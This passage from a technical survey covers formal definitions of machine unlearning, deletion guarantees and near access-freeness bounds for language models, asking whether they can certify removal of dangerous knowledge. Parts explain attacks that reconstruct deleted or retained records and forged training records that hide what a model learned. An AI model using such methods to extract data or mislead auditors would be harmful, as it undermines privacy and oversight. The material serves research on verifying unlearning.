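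Cohen, Smith and colleagues propose an alternative, "deletion-as-control", which lets the collector use Alice's data freely until she deletes it. After that, the collector's memory must have a plausible explanation that doesn't involve her. In the ideal experiment, the collector receives the same messages from other people as in the real one, but none from Alice. The simulator chooses the collector's random bits for this replay. The replay must end with the same memory as the real experiment, and the chosen bits must have nearly the same distribution as real coin tosses, within some ε and δ.

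For example, suppose a collector starts with four random bits. Whenever somebody sends it four bits, it flips its own bits wherever the message has a 1. It starts with 0110, Alice sends 1010 and Bob sends 0011, so it ends with 1111. The simulator replaces the starting value with 1100, which Bob's message alone turns into 1111. Both starting values are equally likely, so the collector passes, even though it does nothing when Alice asks for deletion.

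The message board can pass too if it really deletes the post and the layout of its memory doesn't show what used to be there. If Bob has copied the post into his own message, the copy may stay, because the replay includes Bob's messages.

### Requests that depend on an earlier model

Most research on machine unlearning uses a control model as its ideal. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that even perfect retraining can reveal a deleted record if people decide what to delete after seeing the model.

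In their example, a very simple "model" publishes the sum of its records. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2}, with sum −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, with sum 1. If the sum is negative, everybody with a negative number requests deletion, and otherwise everybody with a positive number does. Only 2 remains in the first case, and only −2 in the second. So anybody who knows how people react can tell from the new sum whether one of the deleted records was −1 or 1, even without having seen the old sum or the requests.

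The choice of what to delete could easily depend on the trained model. Security researchers might show that a published model exposes members of a minority, and other members might then ask for their data to be deleted. A developer who looks for dangerous answers and removes the training documents that led to them also bases deletions on the model.

Chourasia and Shah give their simulator all the original data except the deleted record, and withhold any requests that the record influenced. The simulator must produce a model whose distribution is close to that of the real one. In the example, it would have −2 and 2 but no information about which of them should remain, so retraining fails. Closeness is measured by Rényi divergence, which is related to KL divergence but gives more weight to large probability ratios.

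To meet the definition when people choose deletions after seeing earlier models, a system must also protect the records that nobody deleted. For example, a system might meet the definition with a bound of 0.1 for requests fixed in advance, while each model is Rényi differentially private with a bound of 0.5 for the remaining records. If somebody sees ten models before choosing a deletion, the bound rises to 0.1 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.1.

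Chourasia and Shah also forbid hidden memory that carries over from one model to the next. Otherwise a system could reveal a little of a deleted record with each release, and each release would pass on its own even though together they exposed the whole record. A developer who trains each new model partly on an old model's answers keeps something like a hidden memory.

### When retraining exposes somebody else

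Chourasia and Shah's simulator has every undeleted record, so their definition isn't designed to protect people whose records remain. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show that these people need protection even under perfect retraining.

Their simplest example is the median, taking the lower of the two middle numbers when the count is even. A dataset contains ten 0s, a secret number w that is either 1/4 or 3/4, and twelve 1s. The median of these 23 numbers is the twelfth, which is 1 whatever w is. An attacker who owns one of the 1s then deletes it. The median of the remaining 22 numbers is the eleventh, which is w, so perfect retraining reveals the record of someone who never requested a deletion.

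One could blame the median, since it always publishes somebody's exact record. To answer this, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues prove a reconstruction theorem. It says that there is a task with both of these properties:

- A differentially private algorithm can solve the task once, with high probability. Its ε and δ both shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.
- If the system retrains perfectly after every deletion, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by deleting records of their own. They need to control only ω(1) records, meaning a number that grows without limit as the dataset grows but may do so very slowly.

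The proof uses a dataset of secret records and blank records. The system publishes approximate answers to a batch of questions about the secret records, such as how many of them belong to a certain set, and the number of blank records determines which batch it answers. The answers to one batch reveal little, but an attacker who owns the blank records can delete them one at a time to get the answers to every batch. Together, these answers determine nearly all the secret records.

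This task is contrived. A more ordinary case is k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups and publishes each group's centre. In simulations, an attacker who deleted their own points and watched the centres move could sometimes work out other people's points exactly.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a definition for the people who stay. Let A(D) be the first output on dataset D, and let A(D, y₁, …, yᵣ) be the output after the deletion of y₁ to yᵣ. There must be a simulator Sim such that, for every dataset and every sequence of deletions up to some maximum length,

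Sim(A(D), y₁, …, yᵣ) ≈ (A(D), A(D, y₁), …, A(D, y₁, …, yᵣ)).

The simulator gets the first output and the deleted records, and must reproduce every later output. A running sum passes because the simulator can subtract the deleted values. If the first sum is 100 and Alice deletes a 7, it gets 93. The median fails because the simulator has only the first median, 1, and the deleted record, also 1. It has to guess the unknown value w, and if both possible values are equally likely, it is wrong half the time.

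In the version with a leakage function g, the simulator also receives g(D). The median would satisfy this definition if, for example, g returned the list of records within r places of the middle. The system could instead publish a differentially private approximate median, which might need less leakage or none.

This definition doesn't guarantee deletion, though. A system that publishes the median once and ignores every later request satisfies it, because the simulator only has to repeat the first output. The definition therefore has to be combined with another requirement about the deleted records.

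A language model that reveals nothing beyond its control model can still reveal private information. An adversary may also learn more if it has an earlier version of the model. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues describe a system that first outputs the key of a one-time pad and, after a deletion, outputs the deleted record encrypted with that key. Each output alone is completely random, but together they reveal the record. If a developer has released a model both before and after unlearning, the older version belongs in the auxiliary input.

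The table compares the six definitions. The last column is about a message board that shows posts to everybody and deletes them on request.

| Definition | Real experiment | Ideal experiment | Message board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehrke and colleagues | Adversary sees what the database publishes | Simulator has a random sample of the other records | Fails |
| Garg and colleagues | Alice sends data and then deletes it | Alice stays silent | Fails |
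| Godin and Lamontagne | Alice sends data and then deletes it | Simulator rebuilds the collector's memory from what others saw | Passes |
| Cohen, Smith and colleagues | Alice sends data and then deletes it | Collector receives only other people's messages, and the simulator picks its random bits | Passes |
| Chourasia and Shah | Requester chooses deletions after seeing earlier models | Simulator has all the original data except the deleted record | Fails |
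| Cohen, Kohen and colleagues | Attacker deletes records and sees every new output | Simulator has the first output and the deleted records | Passes |

The board fails Chourasia and Shah's definition because requests can depend on Alice's post. For example, a requester might delete Bob's post if Alice mentioned him, and Charlie's otherwise. Without Alice's post, the simulator can't determine which of the two posts should remain.

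### A game with a control model

Brimhall and colleagues call their standard for unlearning "computational unlearning". A challenger runs the game behind it, in which an adversary has to tell an unlearned model from its control:

1. The challenger describes the training method and the unlearning method.
2. The adversary chooses a training set.
3. The challenger trains the original model on it and gives this model to the adversary.
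4. The adversary chooses which data the model should forget.
5. The challenger makes two models. One is the original after unlearning, and the other is the control model.
6. The challenger tosses a coin to decide the order and hands over both models, with white-box access in one version of the game and black-box access in the other.
7. The adversary says which model is which.

This test of unlearning is demanding because the adversary chooses the training data, which most real attackers don't do. Even in the black-box game, the adversary has the full original model.

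Brimhall and colleagues tried four published unlearning methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They used two simple tests. One is a membership inference score, which estimates from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data. The other measures the KL divergence between the outputs of a candidate model and the original model on slightly noisy copies of the forgotten images.

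The experiment used 128 trials for each size of forget set, with a new random selection of images each time. The adversary won more than 60% of the time at every size, a distinguishing advantage of more than 0.2, and it won more often with larger forget sets. When the forget set was an entire class, such as all the pictures of one kind of animal, the adversary won every time. This result is the most relevant to removing a whole subject from a model, although language models might behave differently.

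These failures come from two opposite errors. Researchers often judge unlearning by its membership inference score, and some methods try to make that score as low as possible. These methods tend to overshoot, so the forgotten images score even lower on the unlearned model than on a model that never saw them. The KL test exploits the opposite error, where unlearned models stay closer to the original than control models do. With this test, the adversary won every trial against "certified deep unlearning", a method with a mathematical guarantee, at every noise level that Brimhall and colleagues tried. The guarantee limits the distance between the unlearned model and a control model, but an unlearned model within that limit can still be detectably closer to the original than control models are.

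Three of the four methods are deterministic, so they could never have won the game. The adversary only has to repeat the unlearning, which fails only if the control model happens to match the result too. If retraining produces any particular model with probability at most p, the adversary wins with probability at least 1 − p. For a neural network with random starting weights, p is practically zero. Adding a little randomness to the unlearning would prevent the exact match but might not defeat the KL test.

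Differential privacy is another approach, but Brimhall and colleagues prove that one version of it makes the model useless. In this version, the developer adds noise to the model's answers and "unlearns" by doing nothing. The developer can win the black-box game this way only if ε and δ are both negligible. The adversary can also request deletion of the entire training set, so the model has to be indistinguishable from one that was never trained. The proof doesn't cover noise added during training, and it depends on allowing forget sets of any size. A developer who wants to remove only one subject doesn't need such a strong guarantee.

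### What a failed test shows

One test that can tell the two models apart is enough to show that they aren't indistinguishable, whatever later tests find. It doesn't show that the forgotten data can be recovered, as the earlier example of the model with shifted letters illustrates.

A test that fails to distinguish an unlearned model from its control shows much less than one that succeeds, because the definition covers every efficient adversary and someone may later find a better test. An unlearned model could get exactly the same membership inference score as its control and still be distinguished from it by the KL test.

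With 128 trials, an adversary has to win about 59% of them before we can rule out guessing at the usual 95% level. An adversary with a true success rate of 55% would usually go undetected. Detecting a success rate of 51% takes nearly 10,000 trials, and if each trial has a new forget set, each also needs a new control model. Training that many models is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models, for which even one control model may take too much compute.

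A simulator with a proof has neither problem, because the proof covers adversaries that nobody has thought of. A simulator can be useful even without a proof. Godin and Lamontagne suggest that a company could publish its simulator's code alongside its own, so that an independent auditor can run both and compare the results.

### One set of weights with two histories

A developer might want to prove that a model never learned from a certain document by publishing a record of its training. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues show that such a record can be faked, which is called forging. Models train on small batches of data, and someone who can choose how to arrange the permitted data into batches can reach the same weights as a model that did train on the document. They can then present those batches as a false record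 of the training.

A toy model that stores the average of its last batch ends up with 3 whether it trains on {1, 5} or {2, 4}. If 5 is the forbidden record, the developer can train on {1, 5} and claim to have used {2, 4}, and nobody can tell from the stored average which batch was used.

Even if permitted data could have produced the weights, they may still reveal the forbidden record, because whoever arranged the batches knew that record and may have chosen them to reproduce its effects. For example, someone who knows a secret number can make the toy model store it by picking suitable batches from public numbers. A simulator with the answer built in has the same problem. A claim that the model lacks the knowledge therefore has to cover the whole training procedure, including how it selects and orders the data, and the selection must not depend on what the model is supposed to lack. An auditor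 would have to check that procedure as it runs, or repeat it.

The final weights don't determine the right control model. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal consider unlearning methods that receive only the trained model and the data to forget. Two datasets can produce the same model but very different control models after the same deletion, and then no such method can be right for both. This happens with the median, where the trained model is 1 and the request is to delete a 1 whether w is 1/4 or 3/4, but the correct result is w. Radić and colleagues also prove that a model has to memorise more about its data to support many possible deletions when the unlearning method receives no other information.

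### From one document to a whole subject

Nearly all of these guarantees cover one record or a small set of records, whereas knowledge of nerve agents may be spread over thousands of documents. Differential privacy extends to groups, but the guarantee weakens very quickly as the group grows. Each document removed changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing m documents changes it by a factor of at most e^(mε).

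For 1,000 documents at ε = 1, the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. The tested model could therefore be certain to give an answer that the control model gives with probability 10⁻⁴³⁴. The KL divergence could be as high as about 1,443 bits, enough for the tested model to recite 72 secret codes of 20 bits each. This is only an upper limit, and the model may reveal less, but in practice the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

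If δ isn't zero, the guarantee is weaker, because each step multiplies the accumulated error by e^ε and adds another δ. At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the total error exceeds 1 after 15 documents, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

Keeping ε at 1 for the whole group would require ε = 0.001 for each document. This is easy for the average of a million numbers, since the noise grows only from one millionth to one thousandth. A language model would need far more noise in training, which would make it perform worse.

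Two definitions of deletion appear to disagree about differentially private models. Cohen, Smith and colleagues point out that such a model can satisfy their definition, deletion-as-control, without any change, even if everyone in the training data asks for deletion. Garg and colleagues also let a collector keep the results of a differentially private computation, but only if people don't delete too much of the data. Deletion-as-control has no such limit because it considers each person separately, so everyone can have a guarantee even though the model still depends on all of them together.

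Documents about nerve agents can reveal each other's contents, just as the friends' votes revealed Alice's. If 1,000 documents describe the same synthesis, removing any one makes almost no difference, because the other 999 still describe it. A simulator with all the data except one document could reproduce the synthesis too. A guarantee for each document can therefore hold perfectly even when the model has learned the entire subject.

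Zero-knowledge privacy gives better guarantees for groups. Gehrke and colleagues prove that ε stays the same for a group of m records, while δ grows by e^ε(m − 1)s/n, where s is the sample size and n is the size of the database. With ε = 1, a billion documents, a sample of 1,000 and a group of 1,000, δ grows by 0.0027, because such a small sample will almost certainly contain none of the group's documents. With a sample of a million documents, δ grows by 2.7, which leaves no guarantee, and a million documents is still very little text for training a modern language model.

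A developer can avoid the factor of m by treating all the documents on a subject as one record. The control model then trains without any of the 1,000 documents, and a single ε or δ limits how far the tested model may differ from it. But the developer must first find all the documents. Brimhall and colleagues warn that removing everything about weapons takes more than deleting every text that contains the word "weapon". The same information can appear in different words, and a model may infer it from documents that never state it.

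## Limiting output probabilities to a multiple of the reference model's

A publisher who worries that a language model will reprint a novel only needs the model to be extremely unlikely to print it. This is a weaker requirement than making the model indistinguishable from one trained without the novel. Vyas and colleagues formalised this weaker requirement as near access-freeness, which limits each output's probability to a fixed multiple of its probability under a reference model. It is the most developed guarantee of its kind for generative models. It began with copyright, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) lists later uses in access control, privacy and defence against poisoned training data.

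### The definition and the event bound

Let M(y|x) be the probability that the tested model gives output y to prompt x, and let C be a protected work. A function called "safe" assigns to each C a reference model R that had no access to C in training. M is k-near access-free if, for every C and every x, the divergence of M's output distribution from R's is at most k bits. With maximum KL divergence, this means that for every output y

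M(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏ R(y|x).

The number k is the divergence budget. Vyas and colleagues leave the choice of the safe function open and suggest several:

- Retrain without C. This gives a control model, at the cost of one training run for each protected work.
- Split the data into two halves and train a model on each. If C is in only one half, the model from the other half is its reference.
- Train one model on a small collection that people have checked and licensed, and use it as the reference for every work.
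- Train only on data from before C existed.

Even the third option can fail, because a properly licensed adaptation may contain protected parts of the original, which a model could then copy without permission (Cohen 2026, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*).

An adversary will usually be satisfied with any of many outputs, such as every text that is substantially similar to C. Call this set E. Adding up the inequality over all the outputs in E gives the event bound,

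M(E|x) ≤ 2ᵏ R(E|x).

That is the whole proof. It works for any set of outputs, even one that nobody can describe in advance.

For long texts, the right-hand side is tiny. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, measured the probability that a model trained without the protected works would produce each of 758 protected 64-token passages. The median was about 2⁻²⁹⁵, so with a budget of 10 bits, M would output a passage with that median probability at most about 2⁻²⁸⁵ of the time.

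If the user pastes C into the prompt and asks for a copy, both M and R will probably output C. M still satisfies the definition, because R is also likely to output C. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor.

Unlike differential privacy, the definition limits the ratio in only one direction. Suppose one model prints a secret once in 100 answers and another, trained without it, prints it once in 10,000. We want M to resemble the second model, even though that makes the secret a hundred times less likely than under the first. A two-sided rule that required M to be close to both models would have to allow a factor of at least 10, because no probability is within a smaller factor of both 1/100 and 1/10,000.

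But the definition can also be violated by differences that have nothing to do with the target knowledge. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) note that a model can violate it by always printing the same, completely original text, if the reference model rarely prints that text. The earlier model with shifted letters violates it for the same reason.

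### From a budget in bits to a number of samples

The event bound leads to a simple simulator, which sends the same prompt to R many times and hands over any answer that succeeds. Write m for M(E|x) and r for R(E|x), and let n = 2ᵏ. The simulator fails only if all n answers fall outside E, which happens with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Since r is at least m/n by the event bound, the simulator's probability of success is at least

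1 − (1 − m/n)ⁿ ≥ 1 − e⁻ᵐ ≥ (1 − 1/e) m ≈ 0.63 m.

The last inequality holds because 1 − e⁻ᵐ is concave in m, so between m = 0 and m = 1 its curve lies above the line joining its values at those two points.

If a model M gives each output at most 2ᵏ times the probability that the reference model R gives it, a simulator that draws about 2ᵏ samples from R produces a given event with at least 63% of M's probability. The simulator usually does better. For example, if R succeeds once in 10,000 answers and k is 10, M succeeds at most 10.24% of the time, and at least one of 1,024 samples from R succeeds 9.7% of the time. The ratio drops to 63% only when M always succeeds. With five times as many samples, the simulator's probability of success falls short of M's by less than 0.01, however often M succeeds.

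With a budget of k bits, someone without M can therefore make up for one answer from M by sampling roughly 2ᵏ answers from R. At 10 bits they need about a thousand answers from R, which a script can collect in an afternoon, but at 30 bits they need about a billion.

For the converse, Vijayavallabh considers someone who draws n answers from R and passes on one of them, chosen by any rule. They can pass on y only if it was among the n draws, so its probability is at most n times R(y|x), and the result stays within log₂ n bits of R. An expert who reads 1,024 answers and picks the best therefore stays within 10 bits. A developer who allows M 10 bits has to accept that M may be as useful as R combined with this expert.

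All of this requires the simulator to recognise a success. Suppose there are sixteen published routes to a nerve agent and only one works. R names each with probability 1/16, while M always names the working one, so M is 4 bits from R. Sixteen answers from R include the working route 64% of the time, but the simulator can't tell from the answers which route works. If it has to output a single route, it is correct with probability 1/16.

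An adversary can easily recognize the correct factors of a number, a program that passes a set of tests, or the password for a login page that allows unlimited attempts. The proviso excludes cases where checking an answer takes a laboratory and several weeks, or where a wrong attempt locks the account or causes an injury. It also excludes advice that can be judged only after someone follows it, such as a plan for avoiding the police. The event bound still holds in these cases, but M may save an adversary much more effort than sending 2ᵏ prompts would take. Dangerous chemistry and biology often involve such cases, so a budget of a few bits is less reassuring for them than it looks.

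### Maximum and average KL divergence

The event bound requires maximum KL divergence. If the reference model R produces an event E with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the maximum KL budget is 10 bits, the model M produces E with probability at most 2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁹⁰, so M practically never produces E.

Now suppose that only the average KL divergence is at most 10 bits, and let a be M's probability of producing E. If we record only whether E happened, the divergence can't increase, because throwing away information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. So

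10 ≥ a log₂(a/2⁻¹⁰⁰) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰)).

The first term equals 100a + a log₂ a. The second is at least (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). The sum of a log₂ a and (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) is at least −1, which it reaches at a = ½. Therefore 10 ≥ 100a − 1, so a is at most 11%.

The exact limit on the probability of an answer in E is about 10.5%. A model M reaches it by giving one of R's answers from E with probability 10.5%, and otherwise one of R's other answers. Each answer in E is then about 2⁹⁷ times as likely under M as under R, a log ratio of 97 bits. The log ratio is about zero for the other answers, and M gives answers in E only about one time in ten, so the average is 10 bits.

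The table shows the highest probability of E that each measure allows, again with R at 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

| Budget | Maximum KL | Average KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2⁻⁹⁹ | 1.1% |
| 10 bits | 2⁻⁹⁰ | 10.5% |
| 50 bits | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 51% |
| 90 bits | 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1% | 90% |
| 100 bits | 100% | 100% |

With a budget of 100 bits or more, neither measure rules anything out. Vijayavallabh proves that this threshold is the same for all Rényi divergences, including both kinds of KL. A budget is meaningful only if it is smaller than log₂(1/R(E|x)), so we learn very little from a developer who publishes k without an estimate of R(E|x).

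Vyas and colleagues know about the weakness of average KL and add a condition. If the log ratio log₂(M(y|x)/R(y|x)) is within a factor of 1 ± ε of its mean, except with probability δ, then

M(E|x) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) R(E|x) + δ.

This helps when most answers require about the same number of bits. In the example above it doesn't help, because the answers that require 97 bits make up 10.5% of the total. If δ covers them, the bound is no better than before, and if ε is large enough to include them, the effective budget is about 97 bits. An otherwise ordinary model that has memorised a few texts has this pattern. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a newer method for generating text close to a reference model, nevertheless uses average KL as its main measure.

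### Combining two models trained on separate halves

Retraining without each protected work takes far too much compute when there are thousands of them. Vyas and colleagues avoid this by splitting the training data in half and training models q₁ and q₂ on the separate halves. If each protected work appears in only one document, at least one of the two models was trained without it. A model close to both q₁ and q₂ is therefore close to a suitable reference for every work, and the developer doesn't need to know which works are protected.

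Their method CP-Δ (CP stands for "copy protection") takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

M(y|x) = min(q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)) / Z, where Z = Σ min(q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)).

The minimum is never larger than q₁ or q₂, so M(y|x) is at most 1/Z times either of them, and the budget is log₂(1/Z) bits. Z equals 1 minus the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂. If that distance is 0.01, the budget is about 0.014 bits.

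Suppose model q₁ has memorised a work C₁ and model q₂ has memorised C₂. Each outputs its memorised work half the time and otherwise outputs one of the same four ordinary sentences.

| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Minimum | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each ordinary sentence | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The minimums add up to 1/2, so M outputs each ordinary sentence with probability 1/4 and never outputs C₁ or C₂. Averaging q₁ and q₂ would have output each work a quarter of the time. Every ordinary sentence is twice as likely under M as under q₁ or q₂, so M is 1 bit from both. The formula gives the same value, since the total variation distance is 1/2 and log₂(1/(1 − ½)) = 1.

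A version for average KL uses the square root of q₁ × q₂ instead of the minimum. In this example it produces the same M, again at a distance of 1 bit, but its general bound is 2 log₂(1/Z) = 2 bits, twice the actual distance.

For maximum KL, no method can achieve a smaller budget than CP-Δ, because if M(y|x) were always at most c times the minimum of q₁(y|x) and q₂(y|x), for some c below 1/Z, M's probabilities would add up to less than 1. Elkin-Koren and colleagues prove a similar limit. When q₁ and q₂ have no outputs in common, Z is zero and no finite budget is achievable.

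The main practical difficulty is that two competent models may each assign a tiny probability to the exact page the other writes, even if neither has memorised anything. Vyas and colleagues therefore applied CP-Δ to one token at a time, with models trained on two separate parts of a web text collection called C4. The budget per token averaged 7% of the token entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the next token is) for models with 350 million parameters, and 13% for models with 125 million. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either of the two models it was built from.

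If a passage has probability 2⁻³⁰⁰ under the reference model and the budget is 7% of those 300 bits, or 21 bits, M outputs the passage with probability at most 2⁻²⁷⁹. But 7% is an average over ordinary text, and the budget rises where one model has memorised a passage and the other hasn't. Segal and colleagues give an example with ten possible tokens. The model that has memorised the text gives the right token probability 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, while the other model gives every token 0.1. The smaller of the two probabilities for each token, summed over all ten, is 0.19, so this token adds 2.4 bits to the budget. M picks the memorised token 53% of the time, compared with 10% for the model that wasn't trained on the text.

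At that rate, a passage of 100 tokens would add up to 240 bits. In the experiments of *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), CP-Δ reproduced substantially more memorised text than a newer method designed to balance the two models over the whole passage.

The k that CP-Δ guarantees also depends on the prompt, so a developer can't promise one k for all prompts without checking how far apart q₁ and q₂ can get. Cohen constructs a case where the bound becomes meaningless for certain prompts. Since the guarantee covers one answer at a time, an adversary who asks again gets another k bits.

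### Rejecting outputs above a threshold

A developer may prefer to keep a model p trained on all the data and correct it afterwards. Vyas and colleagues propose a second method, CP-k, for this purpose:

1. Draw an output y from p.
2. Compare p(y|x) with q₁(y|x) and q₂(y|x).
3. If p(y|x) is more than 2ᵏ times either of them, reject y and start again. Otherwise, return y.

Let ν be the probability that a draw passes. In each round, the probability of drawing y and accepting it is at most 2ᵏ times the probability of y under each of q₁ and q₂. Repeating the rounds until a draw passes divides these acceptance probabilities by ν, so the final model is within k + log₂(1/ν) bits of both q₁ and q₂. Sampling takes 1/ν rounds on average, and the final model's total variation distance from p is at most 1 − ν.

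In the example with two memorised works, suppose p prints C₁ and C₂ with probability 1/4 each, and each ordinary sentence with probability 1/8. With k = 0, the method rejects both works, because for each work, one of the two models never prints it. It accepts every ordinary sentence. Half of all draws pass, so the total budget is 0 + log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the same as for CP-Δ.

A low threshold can still give a large budget. If k is 10 but only one draw in a thousand passes, the rejections add about 10 bits, for a total of about 20. A developer could set k at the median log ratio, so that half the draws pass and the rejections add only 1 bit, but this may change the model's behaviour a lot. A smoother variant accepts some outputs above the threshold with reduced probability, and with p = q₁ and k = 0 it gives the same distribution as CP-Δ.

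Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on an image generator. They added many copies of two images to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, so that the copies made up about 2% of the training set. A generator trained on the full set reproduced both images. They trained two more generators, each on a half of the set that contained only one of the two added images, and applied CP-k with a threshold of 500 bits. The corrected generator accepted 96.5% of draws, and none of 2,000 sampled pictures resembled either image. The log ratios fell into two clearly separate groups, and all the pictures in the higher group were copies.

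A budget of about 500 bits sounds absurdly large. However, by the best estimates at the time, a typical CIFAR-10 picture had a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. Multiplying by 2⁵⁰¹ still leaves less than 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰ for an exact copy. (The bound for pictures that merely look similar would be weaker.)

The same budget would be useless for showing that a model lacks knowledge, because a simulator would need about 2⁵⁰⁰ samples. The experiment still shows that comparing probabilities can separate memorised outputs from ordinary ones, which a developer might find useful even when the formal bound is too weak to matter.

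### When many documents cover the same subject

Splitting the data in half works only if one of the halves lacks the protected work. If we randomly assign each of 1,000 documents about nerve agents to a half, the probability that all land in the same half is 2⁻⁹⁹⁹. In practice each half gets about 500, so both models learn the subject.

CP-Δ then preserves the dangerous knowledge, because it keeps whatever the two models agree on. If both give the same correct recipe with probability 1/2, M gives it with probability at least 1/2, since dividing by Z can only raise the minimum. M's probabilities are still within the allowed multiple of q₁'s and q₂'s, but both of those models have the target knowledge, so the guarantee doesn't prevent M from revealing how to make nerve agents.

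Vyas and colleagues extend the method to works that appear in up to m documents. The developer splits the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part doesn't contain the work, and trains a model on each. For 1,000 documents this means 1,001 models, each trained on about a thousandth of the data. None of them would be very capable, and M would have to stay close to all of them, so an answer that is improbable under even one of them would be improbable under M too.

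The developer also has to know m, and adaptations of a work count towards it. Elkin-Koren and colleagues use the example of Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the singer Prince, from which Andy Warhol made 16 portraits. An image generator trained only on the portraits could still reproduce protected elements of the photograph. Cohen thinks experts could build a dataset of at most tens of thousands of items in which no protected work has more than one descendant, but calls this hopeless for the training data of a large general-purpose model.

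Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping similar works, for example by content or author, and leaving them out together. For a dangerous subject, the developer could put all 1,000 documents in the same half, so that the model trained on the other half sees none of them and can serve as the reference. This might work, but the developer would again have to find them all, which splitting the data at random was meant to avoid.

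### Copyright law and safety claims

In US copyright law, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Near access-freeness follows this structure by comparing M with a model that had no access. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), object that although two authors who independently write the same poem can each hold a copyright in it, a defendant who copied from the plaintiff can't escape liability by arguing that they would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. M had access to the work, so it is no defense that R, which had none, might have produced the same text.

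Cohen agrees that this defence would fail and calls access a "red herring". Cohen thinks any protection the definition offers comes from making similar outputs unlikely. This seems right, because infringement requires a similar output, and if M produces one with probability 2⁻²⁸⁵, there will be nothing to sue over. The argument that M behaves much like an innocent model adds no further protection.

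The argument rejected for copyright works for safety. If somebody could have got the same recipe from R, and R is freely available, then M has not made the world more dangerous by also providing it, wherever M got it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) apply the technique to safety in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Their algorithm draws on several models and gives no answer when the models don't agree enough. For every set of unsafe outputs, its probability of producing one is at most a chosen multiple of the average for the safest models in the group, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance. The algorithm can't help if all the models give the same dangerous answer, and Kalai et al. warn that some prompts that defeat safety training work on many models at once.

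In one respect, this limit suits copyright better than safety. Copyright protects only particular expressions of some length, not names or short phrases, and a model without access to the work would almost never produce such an expression by accident, so a few bits of leakage hardly matter. Dangerous knowledge can be short, and a paraphrase is as harmful as the original, so the set E is larger and R(E|x) may not be small. For a secret code of 20 bits, a budget of 10 bits can raise the chance of a correct guess from one in a million to one in a thousand. If R already gives a workable recipe 1% of the time, a budget of 6.64 bits allows M to give one every time.

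## Generating text within a fixed distance of a reference model

CP-Δ and CP-k rely on models trained on separate parts of the data, so they help little when a dangerous subject appears in every part. Newer methods start with a strong model that has the target knowledge and use one or more reference models to restrict its answers. The tested model M then consists of the strong model, the reference models and the rule that combines them.

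### Mixing two models token by token

*Anchored Decoding* combines a strong model p, which may have memorised protected books, with a reference model R trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The developer chooses an allowance, which is the amount of KL divergence from R that each token may use up on average. To write a token, the program does the following:

1. It computes both models' probabilities for the next token.
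2. It works out how much of the allowance is available.
3. It mixes the two models, with as much weight on p as the available amount permits.
4. It draws a token from the mixture and deducts the mixture's divergence from R.

The mixture is a weighted geometric mean, proportional to R(y)^(1−β) × p(y)^β, where β runs from 0 (only R) to 1 (only p). It is the closest distribution to p within the allowance. In the earlier example with ten possible tokens, p gave the memorised token probability 0.91 and R gave it 0.1. Sampling from p itself would use 2.6 bits. With an allowance of 1 bit, the mixture gives the memorised token probability 0.58.

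Many tokens use very little of the allowance because the two models' predictions are similar, and the unused part carries over. If the allowance is 0.5 bits per token and the first three tokens use 0.1 bits each, the fourth can use up to 4 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.7 bits.

Some prompts, such as the opening line of a famous novel, are especially likely to trigger copying. The program looks for tokens in the prompt that are much more probable under p than under R, averages the five largest log ratios, and subtracts this "prefix debt" from the budget. With an allowance of 0.5 bits and a debt of 2 bits, the first four tokens of the answer come from R alone. It makes sense to be strict early, because in the paper's tests most copying began near the start of an answer.

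The KL divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences of its tokens. An allowance of k bits per token and a limit of N tokens therefore keep M within kN bits of R in average KL divergence, and a prefix debt lowers this bound.

The experiments paired three strong models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) with two references, TinyComma with 1.8 billion parameters and Comma with 7 billion. The two models split text into the same tokens in only one of the six pairs. For the other five, the program mixed probabilities for single bytes, each roughly one character in English.

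To measure copying, the researchers gave the models excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the continuations with the books using six measures. They report that the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between p and R while producing text nearly as fluent and accurate as p's. At settings that reached 75%, it was more fluent and more accurate than every other method they tested. With Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma, 53% of the claims in M's short biographies were correct, compared with 44% for the best other method and 9% for TinyComma alone. Generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with p alone, because TinyComma is small and adds less than 3% to the arithmetic.

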